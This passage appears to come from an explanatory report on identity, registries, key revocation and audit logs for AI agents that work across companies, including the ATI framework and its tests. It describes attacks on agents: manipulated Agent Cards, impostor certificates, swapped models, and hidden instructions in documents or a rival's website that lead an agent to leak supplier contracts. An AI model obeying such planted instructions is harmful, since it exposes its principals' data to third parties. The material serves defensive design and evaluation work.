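A can publish an Agent Card with almost no effort and without relying on anyone else, but C then gets only A's description of itself. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a dishonest operator can publish any card it likes, signed or not.

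A central registry can remove a bad entry for everyone, though not always immediately. Model Context Protocol (2025) launched the MCP Registry as a preview and gave its maintainers the power to block entries that contain malicious code or impersonate another service. Apps keep local copies of the list, so a blocked tool may remain visible in an app until it refreshes its copy. The registry checks only who controls an entry and leaves the safety of the code to the sites that host it.

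Users of a central registry also depend on whoever runs it. Google launched a preview of its Cloud API Registry in December 2025. Google Cloud's *Cloud API Registry release notes* announced in April 2026 that the registry would stop listing MCP tools, and the function shut down on 30 July. The tools remained available, but customers who relied on the list had three months to find another way to manage them.

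Linked directories avoid a single owner, but C must then decide whose entries to believe. NANDA addresses this by letting outside issuers sign claims about an agent, for example that it passed an audit. C would still need to know whether the issuer is reliable. California's registry of AI auditors is meant to solve the same problem for evaluators.

Singh and colleagues, several of whom helped to develop NANDA or AGNTCY, favour the decentralised systems. Their paper ends with a plan to deploy NANDA and AGNTCY together. They compared designs without testing them, so the one-second figure for NANDA is still an unverified goal. They also had too little documentation to assess Entra Agent ID properly.

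### The registries in 2026

By 2026 the central and self-published systems were still at an early stage. The MCP Registry's developers froze its programming interface in October 2025 to prepare for a general release, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry* (2025). A July 2026 copy of Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* still called the registry a preview and warned that its data might be reset. The registry is also only partly central, because companies can build their own public or private sub-registries, as Heise's *MCP Registry launched* reports. A could therefore limit its agents to a shorter list of tools it has checked.

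*We Have All the Cards* (2026) probed 36.1 million web domains and found only 310 public Agent Cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. Companies may have many more on private networks, which this search would have missed.

The same study lists ten ways to manipulate a card to win the agent more work, misrepresent what it can do, or get past checks. The researchers inserted these manipulations into real cards and tested a checking tool that combines fixed rules with a language model. With the best model, the tool caught 97.0% of the manipulations and wrongly flagged 1.7% of unaltered cards. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about five of the 310 cards if all were honest. The tool examines a card before anyone uses the agent, so it probably can't catch a plausible but false claim.

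*Cartograph* (2026) proposes a different defence for tools. Company A has its own language model write a description of each tool, then signs it, and A's agent searches only these descriptions. C can no longer attract orders by calling its tool the best in the world. But A's model may use C's text as a hint, so clever wording might still influence the result.

An entry in any of these directories only helps the parties find each other. Sharma and Shah (2026) stress in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* that discovering a tool doesn't give an agent permission to use it. They have not yet tested their proposed architecture on a large scale.

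### Agent Trust Infrastructure

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) propose a way for C to check such permission without a central authority. Each organisation runs a certificate authority that issues certificates to its own agents. Before doing business, A and C exchange their authorities' public keys. C then accepts certificates signed by A's authority, but only for A's own agents, so A cannot create an agent that claims to belong to another company.

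This removes the need for a shared root of trust, but each pair of organisations needs its own exchange, as with direct contracts, so 100 organisations would need 4,950 exchanges.

ATI has five parts, which its designers call planes:

1. Identity checks that the agent signed the request with its own private key.
2. Trust checks that a recognised authority issued the agent's certificate, and that nobody has cancelled it or let it expire.
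3. Attestation compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt with an approved set-up.
4. Policy decides whether the agent may take a particular action.
5. Accountability records each permitted action in a signed log.

The checks run in ordinary code outside the AI model, at three points. The code checks identity and trust when a request enters the organisation, and attestation just before the agent's model runs. It then checks policy on every tool call, so an agent that passed the entry checks can still be refused when it tries to change a record.

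Nguyen and Husain have released software in which attestation works across companies. Company A's authority writes the approved model, tools and a hash of the system prompt into the agent's identity token. With each request, the computer that hosts A's agent sends a signed report of what it is running, and company C, which receives the request, compares the report with the token. On 15 October 2026 the researchers looked through several open-source alternatives, including AGNTCY's identity software, and found none that let the receiving company make this check.

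C still depends on A's host for the report. C should notice if an employee of A swaps the model without permission on an otherwise sound machine, but an attacker who controls the machine can make it report the approved model while running another. ATI does not include hardware roots of trust, which would make such false reports harder to produce.

### How ATI performed

Nguyen and Husain tested the checks in a single program that simulated a federation of eight universities. They did not test the released software. In the simulation, no reports passed between organisations, and the program compared an agent's set-up with values it had stored earlier.

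The tests covered 14 attacks on agents running five models, most of them small or older. Each attack was tried three times with each of five wordings on every model, giving 75 trials per attack before a few exclusions. The attacks involved two of the eight universities. The table shows how often some of the attacks were stopped.

| Attack | Without ATI | With ATI |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider without credentials asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
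| An impostor uses an invalid certificate | 53% | 100% |
| Someone secretly replaces the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone alters the agent's system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Someone resubmits a transaction that has already gone through | 15% | 75% |
| One university tells another to change its own records | 15% | 71% |
| Instructions hidden in a document mislead the agent | 51% | 52% |
| An agent combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

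Overall, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%, but this average depends heavily on which attacks the researchers chose. Eight of the 14 attacks break a rule that ATI checks directly, such as a certificate's expiry date, and ATI stopped all of them. For the two attacks that policy rules partly cover, the rate rose from 15% to 73%. For the other four, it barely changed, from about 56% to 58%. A company that worries mainly about hidden instructions can expect little help from ATI.

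The perfect score for replaced models shows only that the program rejects a model that doesn't match its stored record, not that C could identify the model that A was actually running.

Language models also judged the results, and four of the five judges had also acted as agents in the tests. The judges agreed on 96% of their votes, so changing one judge would rarely change a verdict, but they may all overlook the same things.

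The checks took about 174 microseconds per request on a laptop, compared with the seconds a model usually takes. They caused few problems for honest users, whose normal tasks succeeded 92% of the time with ATI and 91% without it. The simulation did not include the network delays that a real deployment would add.

### When company A's key is stolen

If a thief copies the private key of A's certificate authority, the thief can create new agents that appear to belong to A. Cancelling one agent's certificate won't stop the thief, who can issue another. C has to reject everything signed with that key, including orders from A's honest agents, until A has a new key.

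Under ATI each organisation keeps its own list of cancelled identities, and Nguyen and Husain haven't built a way to distribute changes. A would therefore have to warn every partner itself. If a partner left the warning unread for 36 hours, as Services Australia did with OpenAI's, the thief could keep using the stolen key there for that time. A also can't prove that the warning is genuine by signing it with the stolen key, since the thief could sign one too.

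With a central service, other organisations could learn sooner that a key has been cancelled. Suppose A discovers the theft and cancels the key at noon, while the thief is sending 100 requests a second. C can check with the service on every request, or check once and reuse the result for an hour.

| | C asks about every request | C remembers the answer for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure after noon | A few seconds at most | Up to 60 minutes, 30 on average |
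| Requests the thief can make | About 500, if the news takes five seconds to arrive | Up to 360,000 |
| The service fails for two hours and C refuses whatever it can't check | A's honest agents are locked out for two hours | They are locked out for between one and two hours |
| A cancels the key during that failure | The thief is locked out too | The thief can continue until the remembered answer expires |

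Neither method limits what the thief did before noon. C could also accept requests without checking them when the service fails. A's orders would then continue, but the thief would have access for the whole two hours.

Letting stored answers and permissions expire quickly is a practical compromise. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) tested a system that checked for updates every five seconds and stored the answers for five seconds. It began rejecting all cancelled requests after at most 5.2 seconds. In all 1,000 tests in which it was cut off from the service, it refused requests once the stored answers had expired. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests permissions that last about five minutes. At 100 requests a second, someone who stole one could still make 30,000 requests in that time.

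C can also limit how many requests a permission covers, instead of how long it lasts. The whitepaper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends this for fast agents. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, simulated an agent that made 100 requests per time step. The agent made 6,000 unauthorised requests when its permission lasted 60 steps, 500 when the authority sent a cancellation that took five steps to arrive, and 50 when each permission covered only 50 requests.

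The last figure follows from the rule, which also has a drawback that Parakhin's count of unauthorised requests does not include. An agent that makes 100 requests a second would need a new permission every half second, so if the service failed, honest agents would stop almost at once.

### Why cancellations can't wait

A list of cancelled keys needs to be more current than a directory. A directory can be an hour out of date without much harm. If C moves its ordering tool to a new address, for example, A's agent may get an error and have to try again. But if C's list of cancelled keys is an hour out of date, C may accept an order signed with a stolen key and ship goods to the thief.

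A cancellation also has to reach every copy of the list. Suppose C has ten servers, and nine have received an update. If the update is a new address, nine out of ten visitors find the right one, but if it cancels a stolen key, the thief can keep trying until a request reaches the tenth server.

Sharma and Shah therefore suggest that tool descriptions can spread gradually, while cancellations may need stricter agreement. For risky actions, they recommend short-lived permissions and an online check. For example, C could let A's agent browse the catalogue on an hour-old permission but check with the central service before accepting a large order.

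Cancelling an agent's token, even instantly, may not stop its work. Huang and colleagues, in their identity framework for agents, give the example of an agent connected to three services. Cancelling its token at the issuer doesn't end those connections if the services have stored its permissions. Agents can also pass permissions on to other agents, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls cancellation along such a chain "largely unsolved".

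*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) adds that revoking a permission may not stop a job already started under it, because the job may never check the permission again. C's warehouse, for instance, might have scheduled the thief's order for 2 a.m. To stop such jobs, C has to find everything the thief started, which requires good records.

### Joining the logs of A, B and C

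Records matter just as much when nobody has stolen anything. Suppose C delivers 500 chairs and A says it wanted 50. A logged what its employee asked for, B logged what its model received and answered, and C logged the order it received. An investigator has to match entries from all three logs to find the mistake.

Sharma and Shah propose that every entry carry two identifiers. A trace number follows a request and everything it causes, and a delegation number refers to the authority behind it. Both are necessary because one delegation can produce several traces, as when an agent compares prices on Monday and places the order on Tuesday.

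| Log | Time | Entry | Trace | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12:00:01 | Employee asks for 50 chairs | T3 | D7 |
| B | 12:00:05 | Model answers with an order for 500 | T3 | D7 |
| C | 12:00:04 | Signed order for 500 arrives | T3 | D7 |

C appears to have received the order before the model wrote it. If each clock may be wrong by two seconds, B's entry was made between 12:00:03 and 12:00:07, and C's between 12:00:02 and 12:00:06. These ranges overlap, so the investigator can't tell from the times which came first. The investigator can tell from the trace, where A's software recorded that it built the order from the model's answer.

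The number changed between the employee's request and the model's answer. If the prompt in B's log has 50, either the model made the mistake or something else in the prompt misled it, such as a web page that mentioned packs of 500. If the prompt already has 500, the fault is in A's software. If the model had answered 50, the signature on C's copy would show that the change happened before someone with the agent's key signed the order.

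Few companies could carry out this exercise today. Otsuka and colleagues report that MCP tool calls are recorded in separate logs with no common trail, and that a call carries no reference to the consent given for it. B may also be unwilling to keep or share prompts that contain its customers' data. ATI protects privacy by storing hashes of each action's details, but a hash can only be used to confirm a copy of the order that someone has kept. All the universities in the ATI simulation wrote to one shared log, so the simulation did not test whether separate logs could be joined.

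Investigators also have to consider who could have altered each log. In ATI's log, they can detect edits to old entries but not the deletion of the latest ones. Each organisation signs its entries with the key of its certificate authority, so whoever stole A's key could also rewrite A's log. Investigators would then have to rely on the logs at B and C, or on hashes that A had published in a transparency log before the theft.

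### Identified agents can still misbehave

If all these checks succeed, C knows that A's agent sent the order and has some evidence of how A configured the agent. C still doesn't know whether the order is sensible because, as Otsuka and colleagues explain, the credentials cover the program that runs the agent, not what the agent will decide next. The same model can respond differently to the same request, and a single misleading document can change what an agent does without affecting its key, certificate or system prompt.

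An honest agent can also misuse authority it has been given. Organisation A might, for good reasons, allow its agent to read supplier contracts and send messages. A hidden instruction on a rival's website could then cause the agent to send the contracts to the rival, even though the agent was correctly identified and had permission for each step.

Some harmful requests look exactly like legitimate ones. In the ATI tests, an agent collected private data from two university offices to build a profile of a student. Staff sometimes need the same data for their work, so Nguyen and Husain chose to let these requests through and flag them for later review.

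Identity is still useful after something goes wrong, because C knows whom to contact, whose access to suspend and whom to name in a warning to other companies. To prevent the harm, C has to look at the action itself. It could refuse orders above a certain value until A's employee has approved them on a separate device. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people could keep up with agents if every action needed such approval, but an employee could easily confirm one order for 500 chairs.
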